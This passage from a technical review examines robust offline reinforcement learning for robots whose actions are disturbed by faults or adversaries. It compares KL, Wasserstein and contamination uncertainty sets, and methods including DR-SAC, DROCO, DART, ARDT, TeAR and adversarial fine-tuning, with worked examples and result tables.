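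The coverage constant $C$ has to be finite for *every* policy acting in the nominal environment. A policy whose actions an adversary sometimes replaces is also a policy in that environment, so data that meet this condition already contain the disturbed actions. A designer with such data could estimate the PR-MDP's worst case directly and wouldn't need the larger set. For a log of smooth expert walking, $C$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

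The tests included several action perturbations. In the table, FQI is the non-robust version of the same algorithm, trained on the same data. "Torque range" means the limits on the torque a motor can deliver.

| Robot and data | Random actions added to the data | Action test | RFQI compared with FQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 30% of steps | Random replacement | 75% higher reward at a 40% replacement rate |
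| Hopper, mixed data | 30% of steps | Perturbed actions, changed torque range | More robust |
| Hopper, D4RL medium | None | Changed torque range | About the same |
| HalfCheetah, D4RL medium | None | Changed torque range, back leg | More robust |

Panaganti and colleagues generated the mixed Hopper data with a policy trained on a robot whose torques could not exceed 0.85, so those data were unusually well suited to testing a change in torque range. That was the only action test they ran on both Hopper datasets, and RFQI's advantage disappeared on the ordinary D4RL data, which they suggest may not have been representative of the change. The HalfCheetah result shows that added random actions aren't always necessary. Panaganti and colleagues also chose $\rho$ by grid search and reported the best value for each robot.

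### Why a KL set can miss a replaced action

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DR-SAC*, combine distributional robustness with soft actor-critic. Their set contains the distributions whose KL divergence from the nominal one is at most $\delta$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P^o)=\sum_{s'}P(s')\log\frac{P(s')}{P^o(s')}\le\delta.$$

If $P$ gives any probability to a next state that $P^o$ rules out, the divergence is infinite. The adversary can therefore make recorded kinds of outcomes more frequent but can't introduce a new one. The worst-case value again has a form that uses only nominal transitions:

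$$\sup_{\beta\ge0}\Big\{-\beta\log\mathbb E_{s'\sim P^o}\big[e^{-V(s')/\beta}\big]-\beta\delta\Big\}.$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, this expression approaches the lowest value of any next state possible under $P^o$, so no radius can make the estimate lower than that.

On the ledge, each intended action has one possible next state, so the KL set contains only the nominal transitions. The learner therefore values the edge at 12 for every $\delta$ and walks there, although the edge's worst-case value is 6.3. The learner with the contamination set also walks to the edge, but for the opposite reason.

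A little randomness changes this result completely. Suppose the robot slips outward on 1% of steps, whatever action it intends. Raising that probability to 10% requires a divergence of

$$0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.01}+0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.99}\approx0.145.$$

With $\delta=0.145$, the KL adversary does the same thing as the PR-MDP adversary, and the learner stays by the wall. If the slips occur on only 0.1% of steps, $\delta$ has to be 0.37 for the same result. The KL set works well here because the log contains slips that resemble the disturbance.

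This also depends on which action the log contains. If the slips came from a noisy motor and the log stores intended actions, they look like random transitions that a KL adversary can amplify. If the log stores executed actions, each slip is recorded as an outward step. Every other action then has deterministic transitions, and the KL set offers no protection, although this log is better for estimating the PR-MDP directly.

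### Where DR-SAC's robustness may come from

The KL formula takes the logarithm of an average over next states, so estimating it requires several next states for the same state-action pair. In continuous domains, a dataset rarely contains more than one, so Cui and colleagues train a variational autoencoder to generate samples of the next state for each recorded pair. Like RFQI, their algorithm trains one network to output $\beta$ for every pair.

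In the Cartpole test, random actions replaced the policy's actions with varying probability. DR-SAC consistently outperformed RFQI, especially when the probability was below 50%. On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft, the test varied the engines' power. DR-SAC scored 240 after a 20% change, while every other algorithm fell below 180. After a 30% reduction, it scored 9.8 times as much as SAC. The training data for both tasks came from policies that acted at random half the time, so the data probably covered many of the disturbed actions.

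The difference between SAC and DR-SAC may come from the autoencoder or the network for $\beta$. Coverage alone can't explain it, because both methods trained on the same data, and neither can an exact KL set on a deterministic task like Cartpole. The autoencoder's samples can differ slightly even when the true next state is certain, and the KL adversary can then put more weight on the worst of them. If the network for $\beta$ outputs a positive value where zero would be best, the estimate for a certain next state becomes $V(s')-\beta\delta$, which adds an unintended penalty.

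If the autoencoder's blur makes DR-SAC robust, a sharper model should make it less robust. The existing ablations don't settle this. On Pendulum, DR-SAC was about as robust with a diffusion model as with the autoencoder, but Cui and colleagues don't compare how widely the two models' samples spread.

DR-SAC trains much faster than RFQI, taking 4 minutes on Cartpole compared with 93. RFQI also did badly in Cui and colleagues' Pendulum and HalfCheetah tests without disturbances. They suggest that its BCQ-based policy constraint conflicts with data containing so many random actions.

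### Sets that move the next state a short distance

Neither a total variation set nor a KL set suits a worn motor. If a joint's position changes by the torque it receives, a motor that delivers 0.42 instead of 0.6 makes the next position wrong by 0.18 at every step. Two different deterministic outcomes have a total variation distance of 1, however close together they are, so a total variation set includes this fault only when it includes every possible outcome. The KL divergence between them is infinite, so no KL set with a finite radius includes the fault.

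Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far probability has to move. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, so a set with a radius of 0.18 includes the weak motor. In *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026) analyse this set alongside total variation, KL and chi-square sets. Like the KL set, the chi-square set can't include transitions to a next state that the nominal transitions rule out.

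Suppose neighbouring positions on the ledge are 1 apart, the fallen state is one position beyond the edge, and the radius is 0.1. At the edge, the adversary can make the robot fall with probability 0.1. By the wall, the fallen state is twice as far away, so the probability of falling is at most 0.05. The value of staying by the wall becomes $1/(1-0.9\times0.95)\approx6.9$, which is higher than 6.3. The table compares the learners' choices.

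| Set | Where the learner walks | Its worst-case estimate | True worst case of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The PR-MDP's own set | By the wall | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| KL, any radius | At the edge | 12.0 | 6.3 |
| Contamination, 10% | At the edge | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Wasserstein, radius 0.1 | By the wall | 6.9 | 9.5 |

The Wasserstein learner makes the right choice, though its estimate is too low because it still allows falls from beside the wall. This choice depends on how the designer measures distance. If the fallen posture were equally far from both standing positions, the learner would choose the edge, as the learner with the contamination set does.

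On a real robot, distance between sensor readings only roughly reflects what the motors can do. The uncertainty set extends in every direction around the next state, so it includes many changes that no motor fault could produce. A radius large enough to cover a serious fault may therefore make the policy very cautious.

A further problem lies in the calculation itself. For a Wasserstein set, the worst-case value is

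$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\mathbb E_{z\sim P^o}\Big[\min_y\big(V(y)+\lambda\|z-y\|\big)\Big]-\lambda\rho\Big\}.$$

The inner minimum ranges over all states $y$, including those missing from the log. With a learned critic, it can select a state whose value is low only because of extrapolation error. RFQI avoids this search by fixing the fail state's value at zero.

### The data behind the Wasserstein guarantee

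Huang and colleagues fit a diffusion model to an offline dataset once, but their algorithm isn't purely offline because it runs the current policy in the nominal environment every round to collect new transitions. It uses these transitions to identify which states and actions the current policy visits, so that the critic can be accurate there. It doesn't use their next states to improve the model or compute targets. Using this procedure still requires being able to run a half-trained policy safely.

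Their theory also assumes that every next state has a probability density above some positive minimum, whatever the robot does. This excludes deterministic physics. It also rules out the case that a KL set can't handle, where a possible next state has zero probability under the nominal model. Coverage still matters, because no region can appear much more often in the fresh data than in the offline data.

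When the other sample sizes grow fast enough, the shortfall in worst-case return shrinks roughly as

$$n^{-2/[(d+2)(d+3)]},$$

where $n$ is the number of fresh transitions per round and $d$ is the number of state readings plus motors. For a pendulum with two readings and one motor, halving this bound takes about 33,000 times as many transitions. For Hopper, with 11 readings and three motors, it takes about $10^{41}$ times as many. For the KL set, the required size of the offline dataset also grows exponentially with a power of $n$, whereas polynomial growth is enough for the other three. Huang and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unknown how the method performs on a robot with disturbed actions.

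### Data from a robot with different physics

*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* combines a small log from the target robot with a larger one from a source robot whose physics differ. Its method, DROCO, uses ordinary updates for the target data and a robust update for the source data, called the robust cross-domain Bellman operator. In theory, the robust update replaces each recorded next state with the worst state within distance $\epsilon$ of it.

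The paper derives this rule from a Wasserstein set, but the two aren't equivalent in general. A Wasserstein set limits the *average* distance that probability moves, so a radius of 0.1 allows a tenth of the probability to move a full unit, whereas the rule allows *every* outcome to move at most 0.1. On the ledge, 0.1 is too short to reach another position, so the learner would treat the edge as safe and choose it. The rule fits a weak motor, which causes a moderate error at every step, better than it fits a rare violent jerk.

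In practice, DROCO trains several networks on the target data. For each source state and action, these networks predict next states $\hat s'_1,\dots,\hat s'_N$ on the target robot, and the target value for the critic is

$$r+\gamma\Big[V(s')-\beta\Big(V(s')-\min_i V(\hat s'_i)\Big)\Big].$$

If the recorded next state is worth 10 and the worst prediction is worth 6, the bracket equals 6 for $\beta=1$ and 8 for $\beta=0.5$. DROCO also uses a loss that limits the influence of very large errors.

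DROCO scored a total of 1,105 on the undisturbed target robot across 16 combinations of robot and dataset in which the source robot had restricted joint movement. The next-best method, OTDF, scored 970. Further tests altered the target HalfCheetah after training on expert data. The table shows what share of its undisturbed score each policy lost. IGDF is another cross-domain method.

| Change at test time | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
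|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly restricted joints | 19% | over 50% | over 50% |
| Mildly altered body shape | 42% | 62% | 79% |
| Next state moved to a low-valued neighbour, largest scale | 38% | 74% | 84% |

DROCO lost less in every case, but it was much more robust to restricted joints, which the source robot also had, than to a new body shape. The paper attributes this difference to the lack of altered bodies in the source data. Coverage also mattered in an earlier test with IGDF on Hopper. With severely restricted joints, the policy lost 72% of its score when trained on all the target data, and even more when trained on a tenth of it.

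None of these tests perturbs the actions. DROCO's update also limits what it could learn from a source robot with a weak motor. That robot's log would directly record where weakened actions lead, but with $\beta=1$ the recorded next state $s'$ drops out of the target value. An action-robust learner would need to keep those outcomes as examples of what might happen, whereas DROCO treats the source robot's physics as an error to correct.

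## What extra data or later adaptation closes the gap?

If the designer can still influence data collection, the most direct remedy is to disturb the robot's actions on purpose and record what happens. More demanding remedies let the policy adapt to a fault during deployment or give it further practice.

### Adding noise during data collection

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) injects noise while a supervisor, either a person or an existing policy, demonstrates a task. The supervisor has to correct the resulting drift, so the demonstrations include recoveries. The noise is an action perturbation because it is added to the supervisor's action, as *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021), a later method of the same kind, makes explicit.

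DART is an imitation method whose policy learns to copy the supervisor's intended action. For offline reinforcement learning, the log should keep both the intended and executed actions. The critic needs the executed action, but a behaviour-cloning penalty should use the intended one, which contains the supervisor's correction without the newly added noise.

The noise should resemble the errors that the trained policy will make. DART therefore trains a preliminary policy $\hat\pi$ on the first demonstrations and measures how it differs from the supervisor $\pi_{\text{sup}}$ over $T$ steps:

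$$\hat\Sigma = \frac1T\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi_{\text{sup}}(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi_{\text{sup}}(s_t)\big)^{\mathsf T}\Big].$$

It rescales this covariance matrix to match a guess at the final policy's total error, then draws Gaussian noise with the rescaled covariance. If the preliminary policy's elbow commands are typically off by 0.1 and its wrist commands by 0.02, the elbow receives five times as much noise.

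Laskey and colleagues compared DART with DAgger, in which a partly trained policy controls the robot and the supervisor provides the actions it should have taken. The two methods performed equally well on four simulated walking robots. During data collection on the humanoid, DART's noise lowered the supervisor's reward by 5%, whereas DAgger's policies earned over 80% less than the supervisor. Untuned noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every motor performed poorly and led to unsafe policies.

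Four people also taught a real robot to push objects aside and reach a mustard bottle. With 40 demonstrations per policy, DART succeeded in 79% of trials and ordinary imitation in 49%. A noisier version of DART did worse, at 72%, possibly because the noise made demonstrating too hard.

These tests concern the policy's own errors, but motor faults may need different noise. If the supervisor intends a torque of 0.6 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 3.6% of the executed torques are at or below 0.42, the torque from a motor at 70% strength. A large log therefore has many examples of a single weak step. But the chance of ten in a row is about 4 in $10^{15}$, so the log almost never records where a worn motor eventually takes the robot.

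A designer could record those states by multiplying the commands by a random factor that stays fixed for a whole episode. The supervisor would have to compensate, so the data would also include the compensating commands that offline logs usually lack. Sudden jerks are harder to record safely. A torque of −1 is 16 standard deviations from 0.6, so small noise never produces it, and producing it deliberately could damage the robot.

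### Logs that record an adversary's actions

*Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) learns from logs that contain both the agent's and an adversary's actions. It extends the Decision Transformer, a network trained to predict the recorded action from the recent history and the return that followed. At deployment, the designer specifies a high return, and the network outputs an action that tended to precede such returns.

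A high return in the log may only mean that the adversary played badly. In one of their examples, either of two actions can lead to a return of 6, but a competent adversary can hold the first to 0 and the second to 1. A Decision Transformer asked for 6 doesn't reliably choose the second. Their method, ARDT, replaces each recorded return with an estimate of the worst case. Leaving out the dependence on earlier history, the estimate satisfies

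$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \min_{b\in\mathcal D}\Big\{r+\mathbb E_{s'}\big[\max_{a'\in\mathcal D}\tilde Q(s',a')\big]\Big\},$$

where $b$ is the adversary's action. Both the minimum and the maximum cover only recorded actions, so the method avoids extrapolating to new ones.

ARDT approximates the minimum with an asymmetric squared error like IQL's. The error has a weight of 0.99 when the estimate is too high and 0.01 when it is too low. If an adversary's recorded actions lead to values of 10 and 2 equally often, the estimate is 2.08. If the harmful action makes up only 1% of the records, the estimate is 6, so a rare attack can have too little influence even when it is in the log.

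Tang and colleagues tested ARDT in the NR-MDP against eight adversaries. The table gives the worst return across those adversaries, averaged over three datasets per robot. ESPER is a variant that relabels the log with average returns.

| Robot | Decision Transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 247 | 78 | 431 |
| Walker2d | 411 | 437 | 469 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,379 | 1,706 | 1,623 |

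ARDT is clearly ahead only on Hopper. Its scores there varied widely between seeds and were far below the roughly 3,000 that a good policy earns when undisturbed. Each method's scores use the target return that worked best for it in testing.

The adversary's skill in the logged data also matters. ARDT and the Decision Transformer were tested on Connect Four, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1, after training on data that mixed weak and strong play. Against an opponent that played optimally 70% of the time, ARDT averaged 0.02 and the Decision Transformer averaged −0.57. Both lost every game against a perfect opponent.

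The robot logs came from agents and adversaries that the researchers had first trained in a simulator with the method of Tessler and colleagues. The experiment therefore shows how to use such a log once it exists. A real robot's log has no column for an adversary, but in an NR-MDP one can calculate the adversary's action if both the intended and the executed action are available:

$$b = \frac{\tilde a-(1-\alpha)\,a}{\alpha}.$$

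With $\alpha = 0.1$, an intended torque of 1.0 and an executed torque of 0.8 imply an adversary action of −1.0.

ARDT also assumes that the two players' actions fully determine the next state. If transitions are random, its approximate maximum can overrate an action that led to a high return by luck. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) adapts the approach to random transitions.

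### Inferring the fault from recent history

A policy with memory can respond to a fault without changing its parameters. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* calls for policies that have memory, correct themselves, and try uncertain actions when they will keep improving through interaction. The paper also argues that strong pessimism can remove actions that later experience would have shown to be useful. It is a position paper with no experiments on disturbed actions.

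Its argument builds on Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*. Like the Bayesian learner in the eighth section, their policy uses its experience to work out which of several plausible environments it is in. In one example, an agent must leave a room with four doors. Only one is unlocked, and an image indicates which. A memoryless policy that misreads the image keeps trying the same locked door, while an adaptive policy tries another. They prove that even the best memoryless policy can do far worse than the best adaptive one.

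The policy needs to know only the current state and how its experience $h$ has changed the probability of each possible environment $M$:

$$b(h)(M) = \frac{P(M\mid h,\mathcal D)}{P(M\mid\mathcal D)}.$$

For a motor fault, $M$ could be the motor's strength. Suppose a joint moves by the torque it receives plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the motor is equally likely to be at 100% or 70% strength. With a command of 0.6, the average movement differs by 0.18 between the two strengths. One step is weak evidence, but ten steps typically raise the odds in favour of the true strength to about 57 to 1. On Hopper, ten steps take 80 milliseconds. If the motor is at 70%, the policy could then raise its command to 0.86 to get the intended torque.

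A log from a healthy robot does not create this uncertainty, because its motors always delivered the full command. The designer has to add weak motors to the set of possible environments. One way is to draw a strength $g$ for each recorded trajectory, divide all its actions by $g$, and train a policy with memory on the result. Such a policy can learn which command applies, whereas the memoryless policy in the fifth section had to average the commands for a weak and a strong motor.

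In the relabelled trajectories, however, the policy compensates perfectly for the fault from the first step, so the data contain none of the mistakes a policy makes while it is still identifying the fault. Memory also doesn't help a policy predict a sudden push, and it is of limited use against an adversary that changes the motor's strength every few steps.

*Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026) learns the possible conditions from real flight data. It adds a learned correction to known equations of motion, trains one policy across the conditions it finds, and uses recent interaction to recognise them when they recur.

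### Measuring the motor's condition

Many motors already report their temperature, current and voltage. Sagar and Senanayake use these readings to correct the commands of an existing policy without retraining it. Their method, TeAR, learns the correction from a simulated fault model in which heat reduces a motor's capacity linearly from 100% at 43°C to 5% at 75°C. A motor at 53°C therefore has about 70% of its capacity left, so the training target for a command of 0.6 is $0.6/0.7 \approx 0.86$. Correct relabelling gives the same compensation.

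For one imitation policy on a simulated arm, TeAR raised the success rate by an average of 18.3 points across seven types of stress. A baseline that inferred the condition from recent history lowered it by 4.3 points. Motion may still contain enough information, because an adaptive controller with privileged access to the simulator's responses to commands raised the success rate by 15.5 points.

TeAR assumes a relationship between the readings and the motor's capacity. When Sagar and Senanayake changed that relationship, TeAR raised average success from 25.6% to 31.8%, while dividing commands by the assumed capacity gave 30.6%. The 95% intervals for TeAR's advantage over each alternative include zero. On a real arm with a hot shoulder motor, success rose from 75% to 85%, or two more successes in 20 trials. With the wrist hot as well, it rose from 70% to 85%, or three more in 20.

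### Adversarial fine-tuning

Ayabe and colleagues continue training an offline policy while faults disturb its actions. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a policy and critic with TD3+BC on D4RL expert data for 5 million updates.
2. Use differential evolution to find a set of harmful perturbations $\delta$ for this policy. Finding them in advance avoids a costly search during the next step.
3. Practise for another million steps in the simulator using TD3, without the cloning penalty. With probability $q$, the robot executes $\tilde a = a+\delta\odot a$ instead of $a$. The basic method sets $q$ to 0.5 for Hopper and 0.1 for HalfCheetah and Ant.
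4. Store the intended action with the reward and next state that the executed action produced, and update the policy and critic from these records.

Because of the last step, the critic learns the value of intending an action, averaged over training with and without disturbances. If an action leads to a value of 10 normally and 2 under the fault, its average at $q = 0.1$ is 9.2. The method therefore trains for good average performance on a mixture that includes harmful faults, which only approximates the max-min objective. It is also unclear how long each fault lasts in training, because the description gives $q$ as a probability per episode but the pseudocode makes a new draw at every step. Drawing at every step would make a lasting fault, such as a worn motor, intermittent.

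The table shows normalised scores under attack, with the undisturbed score in brackets. The faults have the same ranges as in the earlier evaluation.

| Robot | Offline only | Online from scratch, with attacks | Fine-tuned, random faults | Fine-tuned, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 13.7 (111.1) | 57.0 (80.9) | 57.4 (102.5) | 83.5 (84.3) |
| HalfCheetah | 12.1 (96.6) | 27.6 (34.2) | 51.7 (93.7) | 55.3 (89.7) |
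| Ant | −21.0 (119.9) | 24.0 (34.4) | 56.2 (134.2) | 91.6 (130.0) |

Adversarial fine-tuning gives the highest score under attack on every robot, though fine-tuning with random faults scores almost as high on HalfCheetah. Adversarial fine-tuning lowers undisturbed performance by about 27 points on Hopper and 7 on HalfCheetah, but raises it by 10 on Ant.

The method also works with different algorithms. After pretraining with IQL and 3 million steps of practice with SAC, scores under attack rose from 15.8 to 66.9 on Hopper, from 4.9 to 65.9 on HalfCheetah and from −24.0 to 113.9 on Ant. On Hopper, the gain again came with a drop in the undisturbed score, from 107.6 to 73.6.

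A million steps is about 2.2 hours of continuous motion for Hopper, not counting resets after falls. Ayabe and colleagues measure efficiency by counting only the interactions during fine-tuning, so this figure excludes the search for perturbations. With the settings from their 2024 study, one search for Hopper tests about 1,350 candidate perturbations. If each candidate needs one full episode of 1,000 steps, the search takes about 1.35 million steps, more than the fine-tuning itself.

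### When to increase the perturbations

A policy may learn poorly if severe faults occur too often at the start. Ayabe and colleagues therefore compare a fixed $q$ with two schedules. The linear schedule raises $q$ by a constant amount, regardless of how the policy is doing. The adaptive schedule evaluates the policy regularly and updates

$$\bar R_n = \beta R_n+(1-\beta)\bar R_{n-1}, \qquad q \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\big(q+\eta(\bar R_n-\bar R_{n-1}),\,0,\,1\big),$$

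where $R_n$ is the latest score, $\bar R_n$ a smoothed score, and $\eta$ the step size. With $\beta = 0.9$ and $\eta = 1$, the Hopper settings, suppose the smoothed score is 0.60 of expert performance and the latest score is 0.70. The smoothed score becomes 0.69 and $q$ rises by 0.09. If performance falls, $q$ falls too.

Unless $q$ reaches 0 or 1, these changes add up to $\eta(\bar R_n-\bar R_0)$. Under the adaptive schedule, $q$ therefore depends on the current smoothed score and stops rising when performance levels off, even if the policy could handle more frequent faults.

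A lemma in the paper shows why the size of the change in $q$ matters. Suppose the latest training improves the return by $\Delta J$ on average, and raising $q$ lowers the return by at most $L$ per unit. Then the expected return does not fall as long as $q$ changes by at most $\Delta J/L$ on average. For example, if the improvement is 2 points and $L = 40$, the limit is 0.05. However, the adaptive schedule does not estimate $L$, so the lemma motivates the schedule but does not guarantee its safety.

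Each cell below gives the score under attack, with the undisturbed score in brackets.

| Robot | Fixed, 1M steps | Linear, 1M | Adaptive, 1M | Linear, 3M | Adaptive, 3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 83.5 (84.3) | 30.7 (95.1) | 87.9 (100.2) | 79.1 (76.5) | 81.5 (97.5) |
| HalfCheetah | 55.3 (89.7) | 58.7 (91.7) | 63.4 (89.0) | 76.4 (88.7) | 75.1 (93.0) |
| Ant | 91.6 (130.0) | 84.6 (125.0) | 98.2 (124.8) | 117.7 (123.7) | 118.5 (130.8) |

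After 3 million steps, the two schedules are about equally robust, and the adaptive one retains more performance without disturbances. Its 21-point advantage on undisturbed Hopper is uncertain because its score there fell to 75.0 at 2 million steps before recovering to 97.5. The comparison does not include a fixed schedule at 3 million steps, so much of the later gain in robustness could come from longer training.

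### Faults that change during an episode

The faults in the main experiments multiply each command by a constant factor for a whole episode. Ayabe and colleagues say that delays and torque saturation would require a reformulation. They also tested an attack that recalculates the motor factors at every step, using five gradient steps on the critic.

After 3 million steps of practice with constant faults, the score under this changing attack rose from 11.8 to 73.0 on Hopper and from 35.2 to 51.1 on HalfCheetah, but fell from 72.1 to 49.6 on Ant. Practice against changing attacks gave higher scores on all three robots: 85.1 on Hopper, 61.7 on HalfCheetah and 97.1 on Ant. The Ant policy trained this way also scored 103.1 under constant faults. On HalfCheetah, however, the undisturbed score was only 70.1, compared with 93.0 after practice with constant faults.

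The changing attack was far from the worst case for the offline Ant policy, which scored 72.1 under it. A constant fault, which is a special case of a changing one, had already reduced that policy's score to −21.0. Following the critic's gradient evidently produced weaker perturbations than the search did.

The fine-tuned scores are not worst-case scores either. Ayabe and colleagues generated new perturbations for testing, but their appendix describes these as derived from the pretrained policy. Ant's scores of −21.0 before fine-tuning and 91.6 after it were therefore both measured against perturbations designed for the pretrained policy. A new search against the fine-tuned policy, similar to the adversary retraining in the second section, could find a more harmful perturbation.

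All of this practice took place in a simulator, and a designer with a suitable simulator could use minimax training from the start. In that case, the offline data reduce the amount of practice needed but do not replace the simulator. On a real robot, software could imitate a weak motor by scaling each command before sending it, but the robot would have to survive the falls. In the simulated experiments, performance typically dropped at the start of fine-tuning before it recovered.

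### Online practice on a real robot

*FlowDPG* ran its online training on hardware, using two robot arms that place AirPods in their case. The policy first learns offline from demonstrations. It then performs the task itself and trains on a roughly equal mix of its new attempts and the demonstrations. A cloning term keeps the policy close to the demonstrations and to its own successful attempts, while the critic also learns from failures.

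The table gives recovery rates before and after online training, with 50 trials per disturbance.

| Disturbance | Offline | After online training |
|---|---|---|
| Someone returns a grasped object to the tray | 78% | 92% |
| Someone reopens or closes the case | 82% | 94% |
| Someone dislodges an inserted pod | 86% | 92% |
| Someone reshuffles the tray during a reach | 70% | 88% |

Across all four, failures fell from 21% to 8.5%, with the largest improvement on the reshuffled tray. The paper suggests that the robot's own failures during practice exposed it to partly completed states, from which it learned to recover. Ayabe and colleagues' undisturbed practice may have helped HalfCheetah and Ant in a similar way.

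These disturbances moved objects but did not affect the motors, so the cameras could capture the new arrangement and the arms could respond with movements they had already learned. Motor weakness may not be visible in an image, and it would also weaken the corrective movement. Practice on a robot with a worn motor would supply the missing transitions directly, but only for the robot's wear at the time.
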